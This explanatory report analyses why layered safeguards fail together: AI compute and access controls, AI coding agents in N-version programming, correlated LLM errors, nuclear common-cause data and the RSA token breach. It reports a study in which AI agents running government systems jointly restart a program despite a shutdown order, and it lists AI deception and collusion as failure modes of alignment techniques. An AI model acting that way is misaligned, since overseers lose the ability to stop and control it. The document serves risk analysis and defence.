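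The two controls are more likely to fail together if the two firms collude. Heim and colleagues warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" where a developer and its provider are the same company or close partners, because both profit from rapid progress. In the example, if the developer understates its compute every time the provider's records are false, the two controls fail together 5% of the time instead of 0.5%.

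The provider may also store the weights and run the finished model for the developer's customers. An insider at the provider with enough permissions could then affect all three controls by accepting a false customer, altering the records of a training run and copying the weights. Few employees are likely to have all these permissions. Heim and colleagues note that providers normally audit their employees' access to customer data, and that confidential computing can hide this data from the provider altogether. Large providers can afford better security than most of their customers, so moving a model out of the cloud to avoid this shared weakness might make the model easier to steal.

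### When the attacker has authority over the operator

A state can give orders to the companies on its territory, so it may be able to defeat a control there without forgery or bribery. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires the recipient of certain chips in China to screen remote users. The Chinese government could order even a careful and honest recipient to give an intelligence service access, and the screening would fail even though the recipient knew exactly who the user was.

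The same authority lets a government decide whether its own developers must report large training runs, and a foreign compute threshold generally doesn't apply to a model that the government trains and uses at home. The table therefore lists the threshold as bypassed. Bypassing it is of little use to a state that lacks the chips or engineers to train a leading model.

Abroad, a state has to use the same methods as other attackers, though it has more money and can issue genuine passports in false names. It can set up front companies to become customers of a foreign developer or cloud provider. This weakens these controls but doesn't defeat them, because the foreign company can still become suspicious and refuse the application or close the account later. If the state steals the weights instead, the access limit no longer matters, but that results from the capability in the table's first row,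 not from state authority.

The United States has tried to use chip controls to limit what a foreign state's companies can do. According to the Wiley alert, the export control bureau (BIS) had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could therefore lawfully bypass the controls by using the same chip in a data centre elsewhere. BIS (2026) said the purpose of the November rule was to prevent such arrangements through data centres in third countries.

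The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that US-headquartered companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, and that data centres already serving the restricted customers have 90 days to get a licence. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or further licence rules. The US government can threaten the chip supply of a data centre in Malaysia, even though it cannot command that data centre as it can one in Virginia.

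Stan reports that the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Heim and colleagues expect providers to be able to tell training from inference and to estimate how much computation a customer uses, but learning more about the work generally requires access to the customer's code or data. A provider might therefore have trouble confirming that a customer is running an exempt recommendation system.

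A government can also remove several controls at once by changing its policy. Revoking Executive Order 14110 ended the American compute threshold and undercut the proposed duty to report foreign training runs, though it left the proposed identity check in place.

### Seven safety techniques and seven ways to fail

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai used a similar table to check seven techniques for making AI systems behave safely against seven "failure modes", conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. They wanted to know how far real techniques fall short of the independence assumed in their example of ten stacked techniques.

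The failure modes are:

- developers' unwillingness to accept the cost of safety;
- extreme or sudden growth in AI capabilities;
- deception by the AI from early in its training;
- collusion between AI systems;
- "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave widely;
- tasks that are as hard to judge as to perform;
- dangerous behaviour in situations unlike those in training, which they call a failure of generalisation.

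| Technique | How it works | Failure modes that apply, according to the paper's table |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce better-rated ones | Capability growth, deception, emergent misalignment, hard-to-judge tasks, generalisation |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Another AI does the rating, using written principles | The same five, plus collusion |
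| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same five, plus collusion |
| Debate | Two AIs argue in front of a human judge | Capability growth, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard-to-judge tasks, generalisation; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
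| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | Cost; capability growth and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs, and the results train a stronger one | Cost, generalisation |

The two kinds of feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the easiest techniques to add to current models, but they share almost all their failure modes. According to this table, a developer who already uses human feedback gains no protection by adding the other two, because all five conditions that defeat human feedback also defeat them. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, generalisation, so they make a better pair. Dung and Mai conclude that a technique with unusual weaknesses is often worth more research than a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest.

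Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". They reasoned from published work and ran no experiments, and their list of failure modes is not exhaustive. A mark in the table does not show how likely a failure is, so two techniques with the same marks could still fail on different occasions. The text and the table are also inconsistent in places. For example, the text describes iterated amplification as possibly prone to deception and collusion, while the table marks it as prone to neither.

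Dung and Mai's choice of failure modes probably makes the techniques look more alike than they are. They deliberately studied failure modes that can affect many techniques and left out those specific to one, such as the possibility that an AI in a debate finds it easier to argue for falsehoods than for truths. The table of AI controls has the same bias, because a stolen model or a hostile state is an obvious threat to several controls, whereas a flaw in one company's account software would affect only one.

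### An attacker who combines capabilities

A more basic objection to Dung and Mai's method applies when the danger comes from an intelligent adversary. Even if neither of two failures makes the other more likely, an adversary who can cause both can choose to cause them on the same day. A table listing conditions such as sudden capability growth would show no connection between the two failures.

One reply is to define each row by what the adversary can do. The row for a capable state then includes both an intelligence service's bribe at a developer and its forged papers at a cloud provider, even though the two methods have nothing in common. Ansari's study of safeguards built into chips similarly divides attackers into commercial firms, well-funded groups and states. The firms mostly exploit weak software, the groups can physically attack selected chips, and a state might insert a hidden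 flaw into a whole production run.

The table shows which controls fail together because of one attacker's resources, but the result depends on how broadly the analyst defines each row. If "a capable state" includes everything a state might steal, buy or order, nearly every control fails in that row by definition, and the table gives little guidance on what to repair. Narrower rows, such as "a copy of the weights", are more informative, but the analyst may miss what an attacker can do by combining two of them.

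*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) gives an example of how such combinations escape notice. Five AI agents, each with a narrow job, help to run a government's computing systems, and the government orders a high-risk program to stop. No agent can restart it alone. But the scheduling agent can classify the program as critical and create a standby copy, which the order does not cover because it applies only to copies that existed when it was issued. The agent that keeps essential services running can then start the new copy. Another route takes three agents. Of the 31 possible groups of one or more agents, 10 can get the program running again.

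An auditor who examined each agent separately from the system's normal state would find no way to restart the program, even though one agent could do it if the standby copy already existed. Sahoo and Shenk derived all this by hand for an imaginary system, so the 10 in 31 is not an estimate of how often real combinations are dangerous. The example does show why an analyst should also consider combinations of capabilities and what the attacker already has.

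The four capabilities in the table of AI controls form six pairs. None of the three pairs without a state defeats the cloud identity check. The pair of an insider and a distiller is still worse than you would expect from their two rows, because the insider can lift the limits on the distiller's accounts, and the distiller can then copy the model faster and with less risk of discovery. In the three pairs that include a state, the attacker can run whatever he obtains in data centres under the state's authority, if those data centres have enough chips. A state that distils a model gets only part of the model's ability, but a state with a copy of the weights gets past all three controls, and an insider at the developer may be able to supply that copy.

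## Experiments on whether separate designs fail separately

Nobody appears to have tested whether a compute threshold, an access limit and an identity check fail separately, but software engineers have run similar experiments on programs since the 1980s. They wanted to evaluate N-version programming, the method Eckhardt and Lee studied, in which separately written programs decide an output by majority vote. The vote makes software much more reliable only if the programs rarely fail on the same input.

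### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1985; journal version 1986) describes the best-known of these experiments. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification without communicating with one another.

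The program had to decide from a set of radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile. It checked 15 geometric conditions, such as whether three points fit inside a circle of a certain size, and produced 241 true-or-false outputs. The experimenters counted a failure if any output differed from that of a reference program.

The students tested their own programs, and each program then had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson ran every program on one million random inputs, drawn to resemble real use. Six programs never failed. The average program failed on 0.07% of inputs and the worst on 0.9%. But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and as many as eight failed on the same input.

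To judge whether 1,255 is a lot, Knight and Leveson calculated how many such inputs to expect if the programs failed independently. Write p_i for the share of inputs on which program i fails. The chance that no program fails on a given input, P_0, is the product of (1 − p_i) over all 27 programs. The chance that exactly one fails, P_1, is the sum, over the programs, of p_i times the product of (1 − p_j) for all the others. The rest is the chance that two or more fail:

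P_m = 1 − P_0 − P_1

Over T inputs, the expected number of joint failures is μ = T × P_m, with a standard deviation σ of √(T × P_m × (1 − P_m)). If K is the number observed, the test statistic is:

z = (K − μ) / σ

Knight and Leveson got z = 100.51, when about 2.6 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. That z value implies that independence predicted about 126 joint failures, with a standard deviation of 11, so the programs failed together ten times as often as predicted. Poor programming alone can't explain this, because the formula for expected joint failures already uses each program's own failure rate.

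All the correlated failures involved programs from both universities, so the students had not simply learned the same bad habits from the same teachers. Many of the faults were different, and some were in unrelated parts of the programs. Knight and Leveson found the connection by looking at what the programs were computing when they failed. Certain inputs required difficult geometry, and the students got it wrong in different ways on the same inputs. This is the mechanism in Eckhardt and Lee's model, where some inputs are harder for everyone.

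### The critics and their answers

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

Avizienis thought that the experiment measured a "casual programming process" and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. He and Michael Lyu cited their own study at UCLA, in which six teams made 82 faults before acceptance testing and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that a voting system compares outputs, so the relevant measure is whether programs fail on the same inputs, and the UCLA group had not published that analysis. Knight and Leveson's programs also failed far less often than those in the earlier UCLA studies that reported failure rates. They wrote that a controlled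 experiment was needed to show that a stricter process would have made failures independent.

The critics also called 200 acceptance tests inadequate. Knight and Leveson said these tests only screened programs for the experiment, after the students had done their own testing. More testing might not have helped much. In a separate study of eight programs, Leveson and Timothy Shimeall found that even extensive testing was unlikely to uncover the faults that caused correlated failures, perhaps because the people who write tests overlook the same cases as the programmers.

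Mark Joseph objected that the experiment counted a system as failing whenever a majority of its programs failed, even if their wrong answers differed. In that case a voter would find no majority and give no answer, which he considered better than a wrong one. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer when one is needed has also failed. The objection matters less for an access control, because a decision to accept or refuse a customer has only one wrong answer, so two checks that are both wrong will agree.

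The critics' objection about scale was stronger. The specification was six pages long, the programs averaged 554 lines, and the programmers were students. Knight and Leveson pointed out that the UCLA program was small too, and that its specification was longer because it prescribed algorithms, which left less room for the designs to differ. They also mentioned a participant with more than ten years of professional experience whose program failed on the same inputs as the program of a student with none. But they accepted that their result applied to one application and might not extend to others.

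The best evidence against the critics came from a NASA-led study at four universities. The researchers, who included John Kelly, one of the critics, ran 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents that write, run and correct code. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent system, language model and programming language. Forty-eight of these produced a program that passed the 200-case screen.

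| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million inputs, one program | about 700 | 387.44 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected number if independent | about 126 | 115.36 |
| z | 100.51 | 29.20 |
| Average failures per million inputs, majority of three | about 40 | 130.99 |
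| Same, if independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

The last row and the figure of 126 are calculated from the published results. The programs did not fail independently in either experiment. Voting still helped, but far less than it would have if they had.

The AI programs were better on average than the students' programs, but they gained less from voting. A majority vote cut the AI programs' failures to about a third and the students' to about a seventeenth, though the comparison is rough because the two teams drew their random inputs differently. The AI programs probably gained less because one mistake accounts for most of their joint failures. In each of the three programming languages, two or more programs failed together on 419 inputs. There were only 429 such inputs in total, so the inputs must be nearly the same in each language.

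Many programs, from different agent systems and in different languages, made the mistake of computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. If the points form a long, flat triangle, the first circle is larger, so the program may report that the points don't fit when they do. A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity in the specification, which allowed two ways of comparing angles that are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not under the specification's rounding rule.

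Ron and colleagues tested all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and 11,844 never failed in a majority vote. Most of these successes did not depend on diversity, because 10,296 groups contained at least two of the 27 programs that never failed, and the third program could not outvote them. Of the other 7,000 groups, 1,548 (22%) never failed.

Voting limited the damage from the worst programs. One program failed on 10,469 inputs, but no group of three failed on more than 419. Voting protected against a mistake that only one program in the group made, but not against a mistake that two of them shared.

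The experiment covers one specification and one attempt by each combination. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, using 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages. On average, 65.9% of the pairs of programs for a problem failed together significantly more often than expected by chance, and the share was higher on extreme inputs, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size.

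Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independence would have given. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the instructions to the model made almost no difference. Even the best pairing of models scored 97%, below the best single model at 98%, so someone who could identify that model in advance would do better to use it alone.

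### What testing cannot establish

These experiments could disprove independence because the programs failed often enough for joint failures to show up. For very reliable systems, a test is unlikely to show whether versions fail independently. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) gives an example in which each version of a program has a one in 100,000 chance of failing in any hour. If the versions were independent, two of them would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose they fail together once in ten million hours instead. A test lasting 100 years would most likely find no joint failures, and the testers might conclude that the versions were independent. They would then underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

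Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can disprove a model of joint failure but can never confirm one for software this reliable. Engineers also cannot derive the true rate from theory, because the errors come from human reasoning and follow no known law.

AI controls don't need to be as reliable as flight software, but governments will have far fewer cases to learn from. Suppose officials review 50 serious attempts to misuse restricted models and find none that got past all three controls. The true rate of joint failure could still be as high as 6%. If each control fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all three would fail together in only 0.1% of attempts. Officials would need about 300 attempts without a joint failure to rule out even a 1% rate, ten times that figure. They would also have to know about every attempt, and one that beat all three controls is the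 most likely to go unnoticed.

### Errors that AI models share

A developer and a cloud provider could both use AI models to screen customers or look for suspicious activity. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that this can undermine the usual evidence that two checks are independent. The criteria in verification standards are technical, managerial and financial separation between the organisations. Two companies can meet these criteria and still have the same blind spots if they license the same model, or different models trained on much the same public data. Ghanem presents this as an argument to be tested, but other researchers have measured how much models' errors overlap.

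*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues, however, found that stronger models' programs failed in ways less similar to those of other models' programs.

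Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer uses an AI model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviews the top quarter. If 20 employers decided independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If models used to screen customers are as similar as these, a bad customer who gets past one company is much more likely to get past the next than the companies' separate error rates would suggest.

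Adding more models to a panel soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge the relation between pairs of sentences, for instance whether one followed from the other. If k models have an average error correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent voters they are worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

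With a correlation of 0.391, the nine models amount to 2.18 effective votes, and adding more similar models would never raise the total above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independence predicted fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so errors may be more frequent than in ordinary screening, but the corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8 effective votes.

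In forecasting, too, people's errors seem less correlated than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three leading companies on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters.

Correlations between pairs of models can still understate how often a whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including some released in 2026, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2% of the set. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted that they would all fail 2.3%. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems, but Chen found a similar gap in programming tasks.

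An obvious remedy is to use models from different developers, but in one careful test this achieved little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept a false statement, reading each model's judgment from its internal activity. If the models accept false statements at rates p_1 and p_2, and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

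P(both accept) = p_1 × p_2 + ρ × √(p_1 × (1 − p_1) × p_2 × (1 − p_2))

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' judgments, joint errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows why the gain is small. If each model accepts 20% of false statements, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the joint rate from 9.8% to 8.2%. Reducing each model's error rate to 15% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers the joint rate to 6.8%. A company choosing a second screening model should weigh its accuracy at least as much as who made it.

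### From random inputs to attackers

The software experiments apply best to controls that do the same job. A developer and a cloud provider that both verify a customer's identity resemble two programs written from one specification, and both may misjudge the same difficult document. A compute threshold does a different job, so there is less reason to expect it to share their mistakes. But controls that do different jobs can still fail from a shared cause, as the case of stolen weights shows.

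The experiments also used majority votes, in which two failures out of three are enough to produce a wrong result. An attacker who must get past all three controls needs all three to fail. The number of inputs on which at least two programs failed is therefore not an estimate of how often three controls would fail together. It still shows that separate design is not enough to make failures independent.

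The biggest difference is that nobody was attacking the programs. A group of three with the circle mistake failed on 419 of a million random inputs, or 0.04%, which might be acceptable in ordinary use. An attacker who discovered the mistake could submit only inputs that trigger it and succeed nearly every time. Average failure rates from random tests are therefore a poor measure of the risk from an attacker, whether the checks are student programs or AI models. The evidence that separate teams and models can leave the same weakness still applies, so an attacker who finds it in one check can try it on the others.

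Ghanem suggests combining different kinds of checks, such as a fixed rule or a mathematical proof alongside a model's judgment, and expects this to restore independence for the faults they cover. For example, one company might have a model examine a scan of a passport while another verifies the digital signature on the passport's chip. A forged picture that fooled the model would fail the signature check, but a genuine passport that a state had issued in a false name would pass both.

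## What nuclear plant records show about shared failures

The software experiments took place in laboratories, but some of the longest records of joint failure among safeguards in everyday use come from nuclear power plants. A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, so plants have several pumps, valves and emergency generators for each essential job. American operators have reported failures of this equipment for decades.

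### The Browns Ferry fire

On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama were sealing air leaks where electrical cables passed through a wall. One of them held up a candle to check for a draught, and the flame set fire to the foam sealant. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables.

Reactor 1 had several emergency cooling systems with separate pumps, but many of their power and control cables ran through the same area, and the operators lost all of these systems. They used pumps meant for other purposes to keep the core covered with water. Someone who had checked only the pumps could easily have missed that the systems shared a cable route. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later required plants to protect the cables of redundant shutdown systems from a single fire, for example with a wall that resists fire for three hours.

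### How a failure becomes a database entry

The NRC has a risk model for every operating US reactor. To use these models, it needs to estimate how often redundant equipment fails from a shared cause, but a single plant has too few such failures to provide an estimate. The NRC therefore pools the records of all US plants in a database that Idaho National Laboratory helps to maintain. *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* (Wierman, Rasmuson and Mosleh, 2007) explains that laboratory staff search the plants' failure reports for possible common-cause events and code the ones they find. Several countries also share data through a database that contains 224 common-cause events involving emergency diesel generators between 1977 and 2012 (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2021).

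Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, list four conditions for an event to count:

- Two or more components in the same system at the same plant fail or deteriorate.
- They do so close enough together that the system might not have been able to do its job.
- The failures have a single shared cause, and something links the components.
- The fault does not come from equipment outside the components.

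The last condition generally excludes a power cut that stops two pumps, because analysts can include the power supply as a separate event in the fault tree.

Idaho National Laboratory notes that many of the diesel generator events recorded as failures involved generators in poor condition that might still have worked. Analysts give such events partial weight. For example, they might count three deteriorating pumps as 81% of a single failure, 18% of a double failure and 1% of a triple failure.

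For each event, analysts record a cause and a "coupling factor", which is whatever made several components vulnerable to that cause. Wishart and colleagues repeat an example from the coding guide, in which humidity from a steam leak makes a pump fail because maintenance workers hadn't sealed its control cabinet. The database would usually list humidity, the most immediate cause, because plant reports often don't identify the root cause. If the same workers had also left a second pump's cabinet unsealed, the coupling factor might be the maintenance staff.

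Event 0555, a real example of the coding, combines three failure records. Analysts attributed one failure to wear and the other two to a manufacturing error, and coded the combined event as a manufacturing error. Wishart and colleagues cite it as one of several cases in which the coding is inconsistent. The identity of the equipment is not public because the database contains proprietary information.

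### How often redundant equipment fails together

Ma and Kvarfordt's estimates use American plant data from 2006 to 2020. Each percentage in the table is an alpha factor, the share of failure events that involve a given number of components.

| Equipment and type of failure | Independent failures | Common-cause events | Both fail, in a group of two | Exactly two fail, in a group of three | All fail, in a group of three |
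|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor-driven pumps, failure to start | 340 | 4 | 1.08% | 0.55% | 0.51% |
| Diesel generators, failure to start | 153 | 1 | 0.83% | 0.47% | 0.27% |
| Diesel generators, failure to run | 182 | 3 | 1.38% | 1.10% | 0.35% |

When at least one of a pair of pumps fails to start, both fail about 11 times in 1,000.

The diesel generators' failures to start show how little evidence some of these figures rest on. There was one common-cause event, in which two generators failed, and about 153 independent failures, so the raw share is 1 in 154, or 0.65%. Because one event is so little to go on, Ma and Kvarfordt combine it with an average for all kinds of equipment, 2.05%, which they give the weight of about 23 failures:

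(1 + 0.47) / (154.4 + 22.9) ≈ 0.83%

The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09% to 2.2%. One more such event would have raised the estimate to about 1.4%.

Even a share this small can account for most joint failures. Suppose a plant always starts its two generators at the same time and each fails to start once in 200 attempts. If they failed independently, both would fail about once in 40,000 attempts. If instead 0.83% of failure events involve both generators, they fail together about once in 9,400 attempts, more than four times as often.

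Common-cause failures at the plants fell from about 33 a year from 1997 to 2001 to about three a year from 2017 to 2020. "Complete" events, in which every component in the group fails, fell from five a year to one every two years. For a pair of components, the average share of failures that were common-cause also halved, from 4.1% in data from 1991 to 2005 to 2.05% in data from 1997 to 2015, so common-cause failures declined even relative to independent ones. *Some Component Insights from Analyzing NRC's Common-Cause Failure Database* (Rasmuson, Mosleh and Wierman, 2008) studied more than 1,700 events from 1980 to 2005 and concluded that regulation and maintenance programmes were generally effective at reducing them.

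### What causes and links the failures

Design problems, including mistakes in manufacturing and installation, cause more common-cause events than anything else. Ma and Kvarfordt rank human action second, both for 1997 to 2020 and for the more recent years alone. Among complete events, however, environment, human action and design are almost equal, with environment slightly ahead. Environmental causes include debris in the water, heat, fire and storms.

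The coupling factors are less evenly distributed. Ma, Knudsen and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment*, classified 434 events by cause and coupling factor. The table groups their totals into the five classes that Rasmuson and colleagues describe.

| Coupling factor | What the components share | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Internal parts or the layout of the system | 196 (45%) |
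| Maintenance | A schedule, a procedure or staff | 137 (32%) |
| Environment | A room, or the fluid that flows through them | 80 (18%) |
| Hardware quality | A manufacturing process or an installation | 14 (3%) |
| Operation | An operating procedure or operators | 7 (2%) |

The cause of an event often doesn't reveal its coupling factor. For example, a shared maintenance schedule was the coupling factor in 42 of the 80 events that began with a fault inside a component. If workers leave two similar pumps too long between services, each may fail from its own worn part, but the schedule explains why they fail at about the same time.

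Engineers can therefore try to prevent either the cause or the coupling. Better parts reduce the number of failures, but those that still occur can affect both pumps. Servicing the pumps at different times, or with different staff, makes it less likely that one mistake will affect both. Rasmuson and colleagues find defences against coupling easier to assess, because the link between the failures is usually more apparent than their root cause.

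### Estimates that depend on the cause

When a plant breaks a rule or neglects its equipment, the NRC uses its risk model to judge how serious the problem was. Suppose one of two diesel generators fails because of poor maintenance. Analysts have to estimate the chance that the other would have failed too. The ordinary alpha factor used for this estimate averages over every cause, including storms and design errors. Plant operators objected that causes unrelated to the failure were affecting the result.

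Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, describe the NRC's response, which is to calculate a separate alpha factor for each of five groups of causes. The 2021 feasibility study demonstrates the method with an earlier set of diesel generator data, treating all the generators as pairs:

| Cause of failure to start | All failure events | Common-cause events | Share |
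|---|---|---|---|
| Fault inside the component, including wear | 100 | 2 | 2.0% |
| Design, manufacture or installation | 24 | 1 | 4.2% |
| Environment | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| Human action | 40 | 1 | 2.5% |
| Other or unknown | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 184 | 4 | 2.2% |

The average of the groups' shares, weighted by their numbers of failure events, is again 2.2%, so the NRC can keep the ordinary factor in its general risk models and use the separate ones to assess particular events. The zeros are based on few events, and seven failures are too few to show that the environment never disables two generators at once.

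In data on all types of equipment, failures with environmental causes are the most likely to be shared. Before adjusting for particular equipment, Ma, Zhang and colleagues put the alpha factors for these causes at two to three times the general average. For pumps that fail to start, they estimate that both pumps in a pair are involved in 3.5% of failure events with environmental causes, 1.9% of those with human causes and 1.5% of those with design causes, compared with about 1.1% overall. The overall figure is lower than all three because the remaining causes, such as worn parts, usually affect only one pump.

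The difference is even larger for extreme environmental stress, such as a surge of debris that clogs the plant's water intake. Wishart and colleagues, of the research institute EPRI and the reactor company Westinghouse, report an alpha factor of 21.9% for a pair of components, about ten times the average for all causes. They argue that analysts should stop treating these events as random equipment failures, because the debris may both force the reactor to shut down and clog the equipment needed to cool it. Analysts should therefore start with the debris and work out what else it would disable, as they would for a fire or flood.

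Separate estimates for each cause also have weaknesses. The database allows only one cause per event, although failures like the humid pump's have several. About a quarter of the estimates are so uncertain that Wishart and colleagues would leave them out. Ma, Zhang and colleagues add that the cause groups often don't match the problems that inspectors find, and that each group mixes very different equipment. For now, they prefer estimates adjusted for the type of component, such as a pump or a valve. They also warn that as common-cause failures become rarer, there is less data for estimating any of these figures.

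### What carries over to AI controls

The coupling factors carry over well because they describe what safeguards share, much of which AI controls can share too. If a developer and a cloud provider buy the same identity-verification software, they share a design, and one flaw may affect both. A contractor who updates security settings at both firms corresponds to a shared maintenance crew. If the firms follow the same guidance on which documents to accept, they share an operating procedure. A company register that both consult corresponds to the water flowing through two pumps. An analyst can look for all these links before anything fails.

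Controls may also share weaknesses because of how they are maintained, not just how they are designed. Maintenance accounts for nearly a third of the couplings in the plant records, so two firms with different software could still be vulnerable together if they rely on the same people to configure it.

The nuclear rates do not apply to the AI controls, which have no comparable failure history. The common-cause share of about 1% comes from similar machines doing the same job at dozens of plants, where technicians can find a failed generator by trying to start it. Even with decades of records, the nuclear industry had only 13 common-cause events to study from 2017 to 2020.

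The rates also leave out the two kinds of dependence that matter most for AI controls. One is dependence on something outside the safeguards, such as the secrecy of a model's weights, which nuclear analysts would put in the fault tree rather than in an alpha factor. The other is deliberate attack, which none of the database's 16 cause codes covers. The four codes for human action cover accidents, inadequate maintenance, failure to follow a procedure and inadequate procedures.

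The 21.9% figure for extreme environmental stress is a closer comparison, because a capable attacker, like a surge of debris, can strain several safeguards at once. But an attacker can also target the weakest safeguards, so even this figure can't be used to estimate an attacker's chances. Wishart and colleagues' advice to start with the event itself is more useful than the number. The earlier table of attacker capabilities follows this approach by starting with a stolen copy of the weights.

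## Past breaches in which several protections fell together

Espionage and computer security offer better evidence on deliberate attack than nuclear plant records do, because governments have investigated some breaches in detail. In each of the five cases below, organisations relied on protections that looked separate, and one adversary got past several of them. Three cases involve computer network credentials. The other two are older and involve naval ciphers and uranium enrichment.

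### The RSA tokens and Lockheed Martin

In 2011, many organisations gave their employees a SecurID token, a small device made by the American company RSA, for logging in from outside the office. The token displays a changing code, which the employee types along with a PIN. Security specialists sort proofs of identity into something you know, something you have and something you are. *The RSA SecurID Problem* (2011), a post on Columbia University's computer science website, explains that asking for two of the three avoids problems such as stolen tokens. An attacker who gets either the token or the PIN still needs the other.

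The token calculates its random-looking code from the time and a secret number called a seed, and the customer's server does the same calculation with its own copy of the seed. Anyone else who has the seed and knows whose token it belongs to can calculate the codes without the token. RSA kept records of the seeds, so millions of tokens carried by different people all depended on RSA keeping those records secret.

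On 17 March 2011, RSA announced that attackers had taken information about SecurID, but did not tell the public exactly what. Threatpost's *How the RSA Attackers Swung and Missed at Lockheed Martin* identifies the stolen information as the seed database. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes it as the secret keys behind tokens used by tens of millions of people. General Keith Alexander, then head of US Cyber Command, blamed China, according to Breaking Defense (2012).

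RSA's executive chairman, Art Coviello, at first assured customers that the stolen information did not allow "a successful direct attack" on any of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA offers to replace compromised SecureID tokens*. In June, he confirmed in an open letter that attackers had used the information in an attempted attack on the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, as quoted in ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011).

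Much of the first assurance depended on the word "direct". An attacker with a code still needed a username and a PIN, so the second factor was still in place after the theft. The attackers seem to have obtained the usernames and PINs elsewhere. According to Threatpost, they broke into one of Lockheed's suppliers and then entered Lockheed's network as an authenticated user.

Every login check had now failed, but Lockheed's security staff found the intruder in May or early June. "We almost missed it," Steve Adegbite, the company's director of cybersecurity, says in Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013). The staff first took the intruder for a new person in the department. Threatpost reports that the attackers had already started looking for data and removing it in stages. Lockheed then replaced 45,000 tokens, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Offers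 SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*.

The accounts of the damage conflict. In *Written Testimony* to a House committee, Coviello (2011) said that RSA knew of only one attack involving its stolen information, and that the target had called the attack unsuccessful. In *Statement of General Keith B. Alexander*, Alexander (2012) told the Senate that intruders had used the theft to breach the systems of some users outside the Defense Department. MajorGeeks' *Lockheed Martin "almost missed" hacker intrusion* (2013) adds that Adegbite noted that Lockheed itself had never tied the intrusion to RSA.

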